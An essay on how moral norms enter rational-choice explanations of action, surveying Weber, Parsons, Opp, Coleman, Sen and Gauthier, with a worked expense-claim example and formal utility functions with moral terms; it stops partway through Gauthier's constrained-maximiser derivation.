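# Moral norms in rational-choice accounts of action: ends, means, constraints or background

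## The question and the terms it is asked in

Rational-choice theories explain an action as the option the agent judges best, given her preferences, beliefs and opportunities. The approach began as an account of what consumers buy, and social scientists now apply it to voting, marriage, crime and much else. People also do things because they think they ought to. They return lost wallets and turn down bribes, sometimes when nobody would ever know. A rational-choice explanation of such conduct has to include the moral norm, and theorists disagree about how. The norm may be an end the agent wants, a means to other things she wants, a constraint on what she may choose, or a background that settles how she sees the situation before she chooses.

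### The standard model of choice

The social theorist Jon Elster summarizes the rational-choice model in a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), edited by Stephen Turner. An agent has a set of options, beliefs about what each option would lead to, and preferences among the results. She acts rationally if she takes the option that best satisfies her preferences given her beliefs, and takes it for that reason. Economists usually represent the preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Utility in this sense represents a ranking, not an amount of pleasure or profit that the agent tries to increase.

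This requirement is weak on its own. Someone who wants a man dead and believes that sticking a pin in a doll will kill him acts rationally by that standard when he sticks in the pin. The model therefore adds two conditions. The agent's beliefs must rest on the information she has, and she must gather a reasonable amount of it. A house buyer should look at several houses, but a doctor who orders test after test may lose the patient. The agent's desires may properly affect how much information she looks for, but letting them determine what she concludes would be wishful thinking.

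The murderous desire may be immoral, but it passes the test because the model puts no restriction on what people want. As Elster stresses, rationality therefore does not imply self-interest. An altruist can be rational, and so can an envious man. Self-interest is a further assumption that researchers like to start from because it is simple, but the facts of a given case may refute it. The narrow version of rational-choice theory admits only self-interested, material motives, while the wide version admits any motive, including moral ones. Much of the dispute about morality and rational choice is about the narrow version, so it helps to know which version a critic means.

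### Moral norms, social norms and values

A moral norm is a rule that a person holds to be binding on conduct whether or not others follow or enforce it. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) draws the second definition from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that the preference to conform depends on both of these beliefs. A value is broader than either kind of norm. Honesty is a value, and "claim only what you spent" is one of the norms that put it into practice.

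The same rule can be a moral norm for one person and a social norm for her colleague, though the two usually behave alike. Behaviour is a poor guide to norms in other ways too. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did, so no social norm is at work. A norm can also affect behaviour without being visibly followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik people, in which starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen no sharing, even though the hunters went out alone because of a norm of sharing.

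### Weber's two kinds of rational action

The German sociologist Max Weber drew the distinction on which most later discussion relies. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a posthumous English translation of part of his main work, Weber (1947) sorts social action into four types. Two, action from emotion and action from ingrained habit, are what he considers borderline cases of meaningful conduct. The other two are forms of rationality.

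Instrumental rationality (*Zweckrationalität*) is choosing effective means to given ends. The agent compares means, considers side effects and weighs her ends against one another. Value rationality (*Wertrationalität*) is acting from belief in the worth of the action itself, whatever its prospects of success. Weber's examples are people who do what duty, honour, religion, personal loyalty or some cause seems to them to require, regardless of what they stand to lose. They feel bound by a command. Weber thought conduct rarely comes close to this pure type, but often enough to deserve its own category.

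The two differ in whether the agent makes trade-offs. A note by the translation's editor describes this as "counting the cost", which the value-rational agent does not do. She may still be clever about means. Elster imagines a man who feels bound to avenge an insult to his sister and needs a good deal of ingenuity to track down the offender. The man calculates how to carry out his duty but never whether to do so. Elster adds that, in the language of preferences, such a value has absolute priority, so no quantity of other goods can compensate for giving it up.

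Weber accepted that absolute values are always irrational from the standpoint of instrumental rationality, and that the more unconditionally a person is devoted to such a value, the less she lets consequences influence her. He also allowed for mixed cases, which matter more here than the pure ones. An absolute value may decide which of several conflicting ends a person pursues; she then calculates only the means and does not weigh the value itself. Or she may treat her ends simply as wants, rank them by urgency and satisfy them in that order, so that whatever she cares about is weighed against everything else she wants.

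On Elster's reading, Weber comes close to equating instrumental rationality with self-interest, and never discusses the donor who compares charities and gives where the money will do the most good. That donor has a moral motive and calculates throughout. So the distinction between moral and self-interested motives does not match Weber's distinction between value rationality and instrumental rationality.

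### Parsons: a place for norms in every act

The editor of that translation was the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who had already built norms into the description of action as such. Parsons (1937), in *The Unit Act of Action Systems*, an extract from his book *The Structure of Social Action*, breaks the smallest unit of action into four elements:

- an actor;
- an end, meaning a future state of affairs that would not come about, or would not last, without the action;
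- a situation, made up of conditions the actor cannot change and means she can control;
- a "normative orientation", which guides her choice among the means.

Suppose a student has to hand in a paper, and her end is to pass. The deadline is a condition, and so is her health, because Parsons counts the actor's body as part of her situation. Her means include writing the paper and copying one. Her end and conditions may allow both, so something else has to explain which she picks. Parsons holds that the choice is neither random nor determined by conditions alone, and that an independent factor must govern it. He leaves open what kind of factor this is. It could be a standard of efficiency or a moral rule, so the scheme alone does not show that people act morally.

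Parsons's argument about social order, which Anthony King reconstructs in *Overcoming Structure and Agency*, is aimed at what Parsons called utilitarianism. He meant the picture of society behind economics more than the moral philosophy of Bentham and Mill. In that picture, society consists of separate, rational individuals whose ends have no systematic connection to anyone else's. Thomas Hobbes had recognized the problem in the seventeenth century. If everyone pursues private ends by whatever means work best, it is hard to see why they should cooperate when cheating would serve them better. Hobbes's solution was an absolute sovereign, but in Parsons's view this gave up the free individuals Hobbes had started from.

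Parsons turned the difficulty into a dilemma. If people choose their ends independently, the ends are random relative to one another, and stable order is inexplicable. If something brings the ends into line, and the theorist can appeal only to heredity and environment, then those determine the ends and the actor no longer chooses them. Parsons's solution was a set of common values. In his later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people absorb these values from childhood until conformity becomes part of their own motives and the prospect of deviating brings guilt or shame.

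For decades most sociologists accepted the argument and, as Norkus (2005) recalls in *The Problem of Social Order in the Contemporary Rational Choice Approach*, considered the utilitarian explanation of order dead. The argument is less conclusive than its reception suggests. King concedes that order could in theory arise from free and separate choices. He finds this almost inconceivable for large institutions, but that is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof. The argument also applies mainly to the narrow version of rational-choice theory, because the problem arises from unconnected private ends, which an agent with moral preferences does not have.

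Parsons's positive answer also has problems. If people had fully absorbed their norms, their expectations of others should not affect whether they comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews experiments in which beliefs about other people's standards often predict conduct better than a person's own standards do, and notes that new norms can form quickly among strangers. It concludes that Parsons may have described moral norms, but not social norms in general. Even if order requires shared norms, as he claims, that does not establish where they operate in an individual's choice. They could supply her ends, restrict her means, or shape her view of the situation.

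### Three places in the economist's model, and a fourth

Economists have approached the same question through formal models. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, observes that an economist who wants to include a moral norm is tempted to treat it in one of three ways. It can be a choice variable, which the agent selects. It can be a constraint, which limits the options open to her. Or it can be part of her preferences, so that she ranks a dishonest gain below an honest one of the same size. These treatments are not mutually exclusive.

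The first place makes the norm an outcome that the model has to explain. An agent who selects her own norms needs some standard to select them by, and the natural candidate is what the norms will do for her, so this option is close to treating norms as means. Tippit finds the choice between the other two less obvious than it looks. Moral rules feel like constraints because they sort actions into permitted and forbidden and resist being traded off against other goods, but a suitable set of preferences may reproduce the same choices. He warns that this would not make the models equivalent, since two models can yield the same choice and still differ in what they imply about the norm's meaning and the cause of the action.

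All three places assume that the agent already knows her options. In a fourth, the norm may work earlier, as a background condition that determines which options and reasons she considers, or whether she calculates at all. Sociologists who take this view say that the agent first defines what kind of situation she is in, and they call that definition a frame.

### An expense claim

A small case makes the differences concrete. An employee is filling in an expense claim and could add 100 euros that she never spent. There is a 10% chance of an audit. An audit would expose the false claim, so that she would get none of the 100 euros and would lose 300 besides. On average, cheating is worth

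0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60 euros.

An employee who cares only about money and does not mind risk would cheat here, and would keep cheating until the audit rate reached 25%, where the average gain from cheating falls to zero. The employee in this example files an honest claim instead, which can be explained in four ways.

If honesty is an end, she objects to cheating in itself and would give up more than 60 euros to avoid it, say 110. If honesty is a means, it protects something else she values, such as her employer's trust, and that protection is worth more than 60 euros to her. Suppose the trust is worth 1,100 euros to her and only an audit could destroy it. Her expected loss from cheating is then 110 euros, the same figure as before. If honesty is a constraint, she sees that she could pad the claim and rules it out without weighing the 60 euros. If honesty is a background condition, padding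 the claim does not occur to her as she copies the figures from her receipts.

At 100 euros and a 10% audit rate all four employees do the same thing. They part company when the numbers change.

| Change | End | Means | Constraint | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain rises to 200 euros | cheats | cheats | honest | honest, while the option stays out of mind |
| Audits stop | honest | cheats | honest | honest, while the option stays out of mind |
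| A memo about padded claims announces that audits will double to 20% | honest | honest | honest | may start to calculate, and cheat |

With 200 euros at stake, cheating is worth 150 on average, more than the 110 that holds back the first two employees. Both start to cheat once the gain exceeds about 156 euros, so an employer who varied only the gain could not tell them apart. Varying the audit rate would distinguish them. Without audits, the false claim is worth a certain 100 euros, which is still too little to outweigh a moral cost of 110, but the employee who was protecting her reputation no longer puts it at risk by cheating. She starts to cheat once the audit rate drops below roughly 7%. She would also cheat on her last day in the job if her employer's trust were of no further use to her.

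Doubling the audits cuts the average value of cheating from 60 euros to 20, which on the other accounts gives the employee, if anything, more reason to be honest. But the fourth employee also learns from the memo that people pad their claims. If this leads her to calculate for the first time, and she has no other scruple, she will pad her own claim, since doing so is still worth 20 euros on average.

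These predictions depend on the size of the moral cost. If it were 80 euros instead of 110, the first employee would also cheat once audits stopped. If it were 10,000 euros, she would stay honest for any sum likely to appear on an expense form, and her record would look the same as that of the employee who had ruled out cheating.

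## Moral norms as something the agent wants

The simplest way to fit a moral norm into a rational-choice explanation is to count it among the agent's preferences. On this view, an internalised norm differs from a taste for good coffee in content and perhaps in strength, but it affects the agent's choice in the same way, so it needs no separate theory.

### Opp's incentives thesis

In *Norms and Rationality*, the German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp defends this position, which he calls the incentives thesis. It holds that norms are costs and benefits like any others, so rational-choice theory can include them among its variables. For this view he quotes the sociologist James Coleman, who thought that a person who internalises a norm acquires "an internal sanctioning system" that punishes her when she breaks it. Opp contrasts the incentives thesis with the autonomy thesis, which holds that acting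 from a norm is different from responding to costs and benefits. For that view he quotes Lars Udéhn, who held that people do their duty "irrespective of benefit or outcome".

Which thesis is right depends on the version of the theory. Opp's version allows a wide range of motives and also assumes less about belief and calculation. It explains action by the options and limits the agent perceives. Her beliefs may be wrong or incomplete, so Opp drops the requirement that they rest on good evidence. He also does not assume that she calculates, so the theory covers habits and spontaneous acts as long as preferences and perceived constraints govern them.

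Opp's example is tipping in a restaurant. The diner's goal is to appear generous, and her constraint is the money she has with her. Appearing generous is an outcome, because the tip brings it about. If she has also internalised the norm, she feels obliged to tip, and her choice has the further outcome of a good or bad conscience, depending on whether she tips. A narrow theory would leave out such inner outcomes, and Opp complains that no defender of the autonomy thesis has explained why rational-choice theory should do so.

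The example mixes two motives, though. Someone who tips in order to look generous is using the norm as a means, and would have no reason to tip if nobody could see. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List 2007) gives a clearer example, an out-of-town visitor who dines alone and tips in a restaurant she never expects to visit again. The waiter still sees what she leaves, but she has little use for a good reputation there. More plausibly, she cares about tipping itself.

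### The charge that the theory explains everything

Once any motive may count, the theory seems to rule nothing out. If the visitor tips, she wanted to tip, and if she leaves nothing, she wanted to keep her money. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected in 1986 that this concept of utility is so broad that "whatever one does is said to 'reveal' one's pleasure", which makes the theory a tautology.

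Opp answers that this circularity is a fault in how some people use the theory. An explanation is circular if the researcher infers the motive from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In any science, she has to measure the cause separately from the effect. To explain why people save, for example, she should find out their incomes, the interest rate, how much they want to have in retirement and whether they think saving is right. She can then check whether these factors predict who saves.

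That is a good answer, but Opp does not always follow it. Etzioni had described a mother who runs into a burning house to save her child and plainly takes no pleasure in it. Opp replies that she is certainly better off once the child is safe, and asks what could have moved her if the rescue did not make her better off. He has not measured that benefit but infers it from the rescue, which he tells other researchers not to do. So the defence works only where someone can measure the norm before looking at the choice, and economists have come closest to doing that.

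### Four utility functions with a moral term

Levitt and List write the utility of an action *a* as the sum of two parts:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the action's effect on the agent's wealth, which depends on the stakes, *v*. M is its moral cost or benefit. The moral cost grows with the harm the action does to others (which grows with the stakes), with the strength *n* of the norms or laws against it, and with *s*, the degree to which other people are watching. A church raises *s*, for example, when it passes round an open collection basket instead of a closed one. Someone choosing between a share fund and a bond fund faces no moral cost and simply maximises wealth. When the most profitable action is a shabby one, the agent chooses a somewhat more decent alternative.

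Levitt and List offer this as a framework for discussion and do not measure M. M also combines moral norms with other motives. A person who cares about scrutiny may be following a social norm or guarding her reputation, and neither is a moral norm in the strict sense.

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, replace M with something they can measure:

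u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the action brings in, and V is what that money is worth to the agent. N(a) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how appropriate people collectively judge the action to be. The weight γ is how much the agent cares about that judgement, so someone with a γ of zero always chooses the action that brings in the most money. Because N depends on the action and not on its result, two actions that leave everyone with the same money can differ in utility, which is impossible if people care only about the final distribution of money.

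Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov keep the same form but do not ask anyone for ratings. As Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, set it out, their function is

u(a) = v(π(a)) + φη(a)

where φ is again the person's weight on the norm, and η is higher the less dissatisfaction an outcome causes. A player is dissatisfied to the extent that she could have had more under the other possible outcomes. Suppose one person can split 10 dollars with another in only three ways: all to herself, half each, or all to the other. After an equal split, each of them could have had 5 dollars more under one alternative, which adds up to 10. If she keeps everything, she has nothing to regret, but the other person could have had 5 dollars more under one alternative and 10 more under the other, which adds up to 15. The equal split is therefore the more appropriate choice.

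This lets a theorist predict the norm in a game that nobody has yet played. But it also means that an outcome in which everybody gets more always counts as more appropriate. Capraro and Perc object that people do not always agree. In experiments where a lie would earn money for both the liar and the person lied to, a significant share of participants still told the truth.

Their own proposal changes whose judgement counts:

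u(a) = v(π(a)) + μP(a)

P(a) is how morally right the agent herself thinks the action is, and μ is how much she cares about doing what she thinks is right. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, illustrate the difference between her own judgment and other people's approval with a vegan who can buy a steak for 5 dollars or a vegan meal for 10. She may believe that most people would approve of the steak, but she buys the vegan meal anyway. Of the four moral terms, only P represents a moral norm in the strict sense.

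### Measuring a norm apart from behaviour

Krupka and Weber collected norm ratings for the dictator game from one group of people and choices in the game from another. In this game one player, the dictator, decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. In the standard version the dictator starts with 10 dollars and the recipient with nothing. In their "bully" version each starts with 5 dollars, and the dictator may give or take up to 5. The eleven possible final divisions are the same in both versions.

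The 199 raters only read about one of the games. For each possible action they chose one of four labels, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which the researchers scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Raters earned a bonus if their answer on a randomly chosen action matched the most common answer in their session, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say, whatever they believed themselves. If people share an understanding of what is proper, the obvious way to match each other is to answer according to it.

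| Dictator's and recipient's final money | Mean rating, standard game | Mean rating, bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters thought it worse to end up with 8 dollars by taking 3 than by giving only 2. The gap between the games was largest for the moderately selfish divisions. The likely result is that more dictators will split the money equally in the bully game, because any other division is more shameful there, and that those who don't will more often take everything, because taking a little is nearly as bad as taking it all.

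A separate group of 106 dictators then played for real money, dividing the notes between two envelopes out of sight of the others. A few gave away more than half. Among the rest, 17% split equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who left the recipient with less than half, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Both differences were statistically significant. The fitted weights imply that a typical dictator would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

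This largely answers the charge of tautology, at least for N. The raters never played the game, so Krupka and Weber could not have inferred the norm from the behaviour they wanted to explain. They did estimate the weight γ from the dictators' choices, however, so it could reflect motives other than following the norm. The weight is reasonably stable across experiments, but not constant. In data from a study that let dictators quietly leave the game with the full 10 dollars, the price of propriety was 5.68 dollars, almost the same as in their own experiment. In data from an experiment by List, it was 2.67 dollars, with a wide margin of error.

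Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured sensitivity to norms outside such games. In their task, as Capraro and colleagues describe it, participants steer a figure past five red traffic lights and lose money for every second they wait. Participants' total waiting time predicted how much they gave in the dictator game and how much they contributed to a common pool.

Later work supports the ratings more firmly than the behaviour. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found similar ratings for dictator-game giving whether the raters were dictators, recipients or uninvolved third parties, so self-serving bias does not seem to drive them. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) confirmed with 751 Americans online that people rate taking as worse than not giving. But about half of the participants who received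 Krupka and Weber's task misunderstood it at first. Asking people directly how appropriate each action was, with no bonus for matching anyone, predicted the original dictators' choices better, though Huffman, Kohno and colleagues warn that direct answers may be less honest where a norm is controversial. Capraro and colleagues list several experiments that did not find dictators more generous when the game involved taking. These results do not directly refute Krupka and Weber, who predicted a change in the spread of choices and not in the average, but they are a reason for caution.

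It is also uncertain whether the shared judgement or the personal one motivates people. Capraro and Perc argue that in anonymous choices it is the personal one. They cite an experiment by Schram and Charness in which dictators who received advice about what they ought to do gave more only if their choices were public. They also report that asking people what they personally thought morally right raised online donations to charity by 44%. Yet reminders of what others approve of increase cooperation in some other anonymous games, and when the two norms conflict, people differ in which they follow. Bašić and Verrina's function therefore seems the safer choice, because it gives each kind of norm its own weight.

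### The expense claim again

Krupka and Weber's function can be applied to the employee who could add 100 euros to her expenses. Suppose a euro is worth one unit of utility, an honest claim is rated 1, a padded claim is rated −1, and her γ is 55. With a 10% chance of an audit, padding is worth 60 euros on average.

Honest claim: 0 + 55 × 1 = 55

Padded claim: 60 + 55 × (−1) = 5

She files honestly. The two ratings differ by two points, so her moral loss from cheating is equivalent to 2 × 55 = 110 euros, the figure assumed for her earlier.

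The function becomes informative, rather than just redescribing her, when the norm varies. Suppose she moves to an office where everyone regards padding as only somewhat inappropriate, a rating of −1/3. Her character has not changed, so γ is still 55, but the moral cost of cheating falls to about 73 euros. With audits at 10% she stays honest. If audits stop, padding the claim is sure to gain her 100 euros, so she does it, though she would not have in her old office. If her own conviction matters instead, as in Capraro and Perc's function, she stays honest in both offices. A researcher who surveyed opinion in each office beforehand could test which prediction holds.

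An agent with a fixed moral cost will cheat once the false amount is large enough. But Levitt and List expect the moral penalty to rise with the stakes, and note that people forgive shoplifting far more readily than embezzling millions. Suppose the moral cost is 1.1 times whatever she overclaims, which is still 110 euros for a false 100. A false claim of *x* euros is then worth 0.9*x* − 30 on average and costs her 1.1*x*, so she never cheats. Even a moderate moral cost can therefore produce the same record as refusing to weigh honesty against money at all, if it grows with the sum.

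### Whether the agent gains by being good

Etzioni also argued that pleasure differs from the sense of affirmation that comes from living up to a moral commitment, since commitments are often "taxing rather than pleasurable". He therefore wanted more than one kind of utility. He granted that a theorist could define an overarching utility to cover both, but thought the theorist would then no longer be able to tell motives apart.

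Opp replies that a researcher can classify motives as finely as she likes within a single theory. He also points out that Etzioni himself allowed that people who feel both kinds of pull can form "summary feelings" and reach a decision. If they can do that, Opp argues, they are comparing the two on a common scale, and a single ranking will represent the result. This seems right for ordinary cases, and the functions above do the same when they keep money and morality as separate terms and then add them. It is less convincing for someone who, like Weber's value-rational agent, refuses to trade one for the other at all.

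Opp goes further and says that people who maximise utility enhance their own well-being. The theory does not need this claim, which is open to an objection the economist Amartya Sen had made in *Rational Fools* (1977). Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's suffering makes her feel worse and she tries to relieve it. She acts from commitment when she does what she thinks right even though she expects an available alternative to leave her better off. In Sen's example, a person who tries to stop torture because the thought of it sickens her acts from sympathy. If the thought does not make her feel worse off, but she believes torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, that is commitment.

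Economists can handle sympathy easily, because relieving the other person's suffering also benefits the sympathiser. Commitment is harder, because what a person chooses may not be what is best for her. Economists used a single preference ranking to represent her choices, her interests and her welfare, and Sen thought that anyone who had only one ranking would be something of a fool.

The difference matters for Coleman's picture of an inner system of punishments. Suppose the employee could take a pill that removed all guilt about padding a claim. If her honesty is only a means of avoiding guilt, she should take the pill and pad the claim. If she refuses because the claim would still be false, honesty is an end for her, and no account of her inner rewards explains why.

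The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Sen in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005). He agreed that many different things influence choice but denied that economists need several concepts of preference. He argued that they should use the word for a person's ranking of the alternatives, all things considered. Her commitments help shape this ranking, so when she acts on them she does what she prefers, even if it makes her worse off. The mother in the fire ranks saving her child above staying outside, and nobody has to show that she benefits from doing so.

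Hausman's definition protects the preference account from Sen's objection about commitment, and it fits economists' own view of utility as a ranking better than a definition based on well-being does. Sen's later argument that a ranking may depend on which options are available is a separate difficulty. But if preferences already include every consideration, economists can no longer assume that people are better off for getting what they prefer. Saying that the employee preferred to be honest also explains little, because the explanation has to come from whatever produced the ranking. Measuring motives independently is therefore as necessary as before.

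### Preferring an outcome and following a rule

A different objection is that moral preferences are the wrong kind of preference to add to a utility function. Vanberg (2008), in *On the Economics of Moral Preferences*, criticises economists who respond to evidence of moral conduct in this way. He argues that they overlook the difference between preferring an outcome and preferring an action, and that moral preferences are for actions. In his view, a theory that assesses the rationality of single actions cannot deal with these preferences consistently and should be replaced by a theory of rule-following behaviour.

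Vanberg's distinction is real, but it does not show that a utility function is unable to describe moral conduct. Suppose the employee could stop two colleagues from padding their claims by padding her own. She should do so if she wants there to be as few false claims as possible, but not if she objects to making a false claim herself. The better utility functions already allow for this difference because N and P are ratings of actions. Krupka and Weber chose their definition because norms typically prescribe actions rather than outcomes.

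The objection has more force when the function is meant as an explanation. Taken literally, the formula implies that the employee compares 60 euros with her moral cost every time she fills in a form. Someone who follows a rule of honest accounting makes no such comparison. If her conduct is rational, that may be because the rule serves her well over a whole career, even though breaking it would benefit her on some days.

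Opp replies to this as well, by comparing spontaneous norm-following to a commuter's habit. A man who moves to a new flat works out the quickest way to his office, perhaps tries a few routes, and then takes the underground every morning without thinking about it. Calculating takes effort, so it is sensible to stop, and he thinks again only if the advantages and disadvantages change. Opp adds that people first acquired their norms through reward and punishment. That doesn't show that they still follow them to gain rewards or avoid punishment, because a person can learn honesty through rewards and later be honest without expecting any.

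The commuter comparison suggests where the two theories differ. If the underground is closed for a day, the commuter takes the bus and thinks no more about it. An employee whose honesty is a habit of that kind should likewise make an exception when she notices a large, safe, one-off gain from dishonesty. An employee with a settled disposition to follow the rule would forgo the gain, even though the rule is worth no more to her that day than on any other.

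## Moral norms as means to other ends

An employee who files honest claims even on a day when cheating would pay may still have a selfish reason for being that sort of person. More generally, people may follow moral norms because this gets them other things they want, such as a good name or partners who trust them. That idea covers three separate claims:

- A norm exists because it serves the people who uphold it.
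- A person obeys a norm because obeying pays.
- A person does well to become someone who obeys.

A norm can serve some people's ends without serving everyone's, and a person can obey it for her own ends without being disposed to obey it in general. An office may have a no-smoking norm because it suits the non-smokers, although the smokers would be better off without it. A smoker who obeys only because she fears a confrontation has not acquired a general disposition to obey, since she will smoke when the building is empty.

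### How a group comes to want a norm

Parsons and his followers began with norms and used them to explain conduct. Coleman (1990), in *Foundations of Social Theory*, wanted to explain the norms themselves. If a theory starts from norms, he argued, individuals enter it only as people who conform or deviate. He also refused to explain a social arrangement by its usefulness to society, because such explanations take for granted the social organisation that a theory ought to explain. So he had to show how people with their own interests would bring a norm about, rather than simply point out that it is useful.

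For Coleman, a group with a norm has a collective right to control certain actions of its members. The smoker alone decides whether to smoke until there is a no-smoking norm, after which the others think they are entitled to stop her. Opp (2018), in *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms*, reconstructs how Coleman thought this change comes about.

In Coleman's account, the demand for a norm starts with an externality, which is a cost or benefit that an action brings to other people. If factories pollute a river, for example, the fishermen downstream catch less. Because the pollution harms all the fishermen in a similar way, they share an interest in limiting it. They might not need a norm if each could pay the factories to stop, as a non-smoker might pay her neighbour to put out his cigarette. But such deals are often too costly to arrange, and people disapprove of them.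 Opp adds that people could abuse them by taking up smoking in order to be paid to stop. Coleman therefore holds that people come to want a norm when an action affects many of them alike, they cannot easily trade the right to control it, and no single person would profit from buying that right.

Wanting a norm does not produce one, however, because somebody has to enforce it. Coleman illustrates the difficulty with Aesop's fable of the mice, who would all be safer if the cat wore a bell, though no mouse wants to put it on. Economists call something a public good if everyone in a group can enjoy it whether or not they contributed. Clean air is a public good, and people are tempted to leave the work of providing it to others. Punishing polluters is also a public good, so people are tempted to leave that to others too, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

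Suppose that padded expense claims are paid out of a bonus pool shared equally by ten colleagues, so a false claim of 100 euros costs each of them 10. Any of them could prevent it by confronting the cheat, but would find the confrontation as bad as losing 15 euros. If one of them spoke up, the ten together would be better off by the equivalent of 85 euros. Yet nobody does, because the person who spoke up would save only 10 euros for herself, which is not enough to make up for the unpleasantness.

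Coleman's solution is that people with close relationships can share the unpleasantness of confronting the cheat. If two friends do it together, each bears 7.50 euros' worth to save 10 euros. Each would still prefer the other to do it alone, but friends can hold each other to an agreement. They can also thank a friend who confronts the cheat alone, which is enough to motivate her if the thanks are worth more than 5 euros to her. Opp thinks Coleman's model should include such reactions to people who do or don't punish.

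He doubts, though, that closer ties always mean more enforcement. People may hesitate to punish a close friend as severely as an acquaintance, so enforcement might first rise with closeness and then fall. Friends can also enforce the opposite of what the group needs. If the police are likely to crush a demonstration, a would-be protester's friends may praise her for staying home.

Opp also limits the theory's range. People tolerate minor nuisances, such as crying children on a train, so an externality has to be serious enough before anyone wants a norm. Some norms, including many table manners, spread because people imitate a higher class, even though there is no harm to prevent. Such cases are less of a problem for an account of moral norms, which mostly concern conduct that affects others.

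Opp's more serious criticism is that Coleman explains sanctioning but not norms. Coleman defines a norm by what people regard as correct, but his argument shows only why they would reward and punish. The ten colleagues could punish padding because it costs them money, without thinking it wrong. Opp considers several ways to fill the gap. Punishing an action might lead people to think it wrong, thinking it wrong might lead them to punish it, or close relationships might produce both. He leaves the choice to further research.

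The gap matters a good deal for moral norms. The colleagues obviously benefit from working with people who would feel guilty about padding a claim, because nobody has to watch them. This may explain why groups teach honesty, but not why anyone accepts the lesson, since the person who learns to feel guilty is worse off for it. In *Norms and Rationality*, Opp concludes from the literature that norms generally emerge because they increase the well-being of the people involved, as those people see it. That is plausible where everyone gains from everyone's restraint, but much less so where one group restrains another, as the non-smokers do. Coleman's account does not depend on Opp's conclusion.

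### Obeying because it pays

Once others enforce a norm, the person subject to it has a simple reason to comply. Whether she does so then depends largely on how likely she is to be caught, as it did with the audits of expense claims. Opp notes that it is easier to see who smokes than who sorts their rubbish or votes, so sanctions should explain smokers' restraint better than they explain recycling.

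The explanation also relies on people who punish, and they need a reason to do so. If they punish only because they fear being punished for letting an offence pass, then others must be ready to punish them, and those others need a reason too. The chain has to end with someone who punishes for a different reason. She may want a friend's thanks, as in Coleman's account, or she may be angry or think that cheats deserve it. In the last case, one person's self-interested obedience depends on another person's moral conviction. Opp mentions the possibility that evolution made people willing to punish even against their own interests, because this helped the small groups in which they once lived, but he jokes that people turn to evolution when they have no other explanation.

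Reputation avoids much of this difficulty. An employer who hears that an applicant falsified her expenses hires somebody else out of self-interest, so she loses a job without anyone needing to punish her. In *Norms, Rationality, and Communication*, Engert uses reputation to explain social norms without assuming conscience, habit, altruism or a wish for esteem. He also avoids relying on the hidden personal traits that most theories of this kind need. In the legal scholar Eric Posner's model, for instance, that trait is patience. People comply with norms to show that they are patient, since patient people value future dealings and therefore make better partners.

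If concern for reputation is enough to make people follow moral norms, a narrow rational-choice theory can explain much decent behaviour, but only behaviour that others are likely to find out about. A diner who tips in a town she will never revisit has little reputation to protect, and someone who returns a lost wallet unseen has none. Sanctions and reputation can make someone behave as if she held a moral norm, but this does not by itself explain why she holds it.

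Hobbes has a character called the Fool raise the difficulty. The Fool accepts that people make agreements and that others call it unjust to break them, but he asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable, especially if the gain is so large that he need not fear anyone's blame or power. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Hobbes's answer, the absolute sovereign, as political. The philosopher David Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which reason alone leads people to keep their agreements.

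### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier gave that answer its fullest form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he asks which of two kinds of people is better off. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for herself. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

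The two kinds differ in a prisoner's dilemma. Two people have made an agreement, and each can keep it or break it. Someone who breaks it while the other keeps it gets 1, and the other gets 0. If both keep it, each gets *u*₂, and if both break it, each gets *u*₁, where 1 > *u*₂ > *u*₁ > 0. Each person does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it.

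Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are disposed to do. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, *p* is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, *q* is the chance that the straightforward maximiser exploits the constrained one. In all other cases, both sides break the agreement and get *u*₁.

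A constrained maximiser therefore starts from *u*₁. With probability *rp* she meets a partner and they recognise each other, which improves her payoff by *u*₂ − *u*₁. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* she meets someone who exploits her, and she loses *u*₁. On average she gets

*C* = *u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *u*₁. He does better only if he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her. This happens with probability *rq* and improves his payoff by 1 − *u*₁, so on average he gets

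*S* = *u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).

Constraint pays if *C* is greater than *S*. Subtracting *u*₁ from both and collecting the terms in *q* gives

*rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) > *q*[*r*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁],

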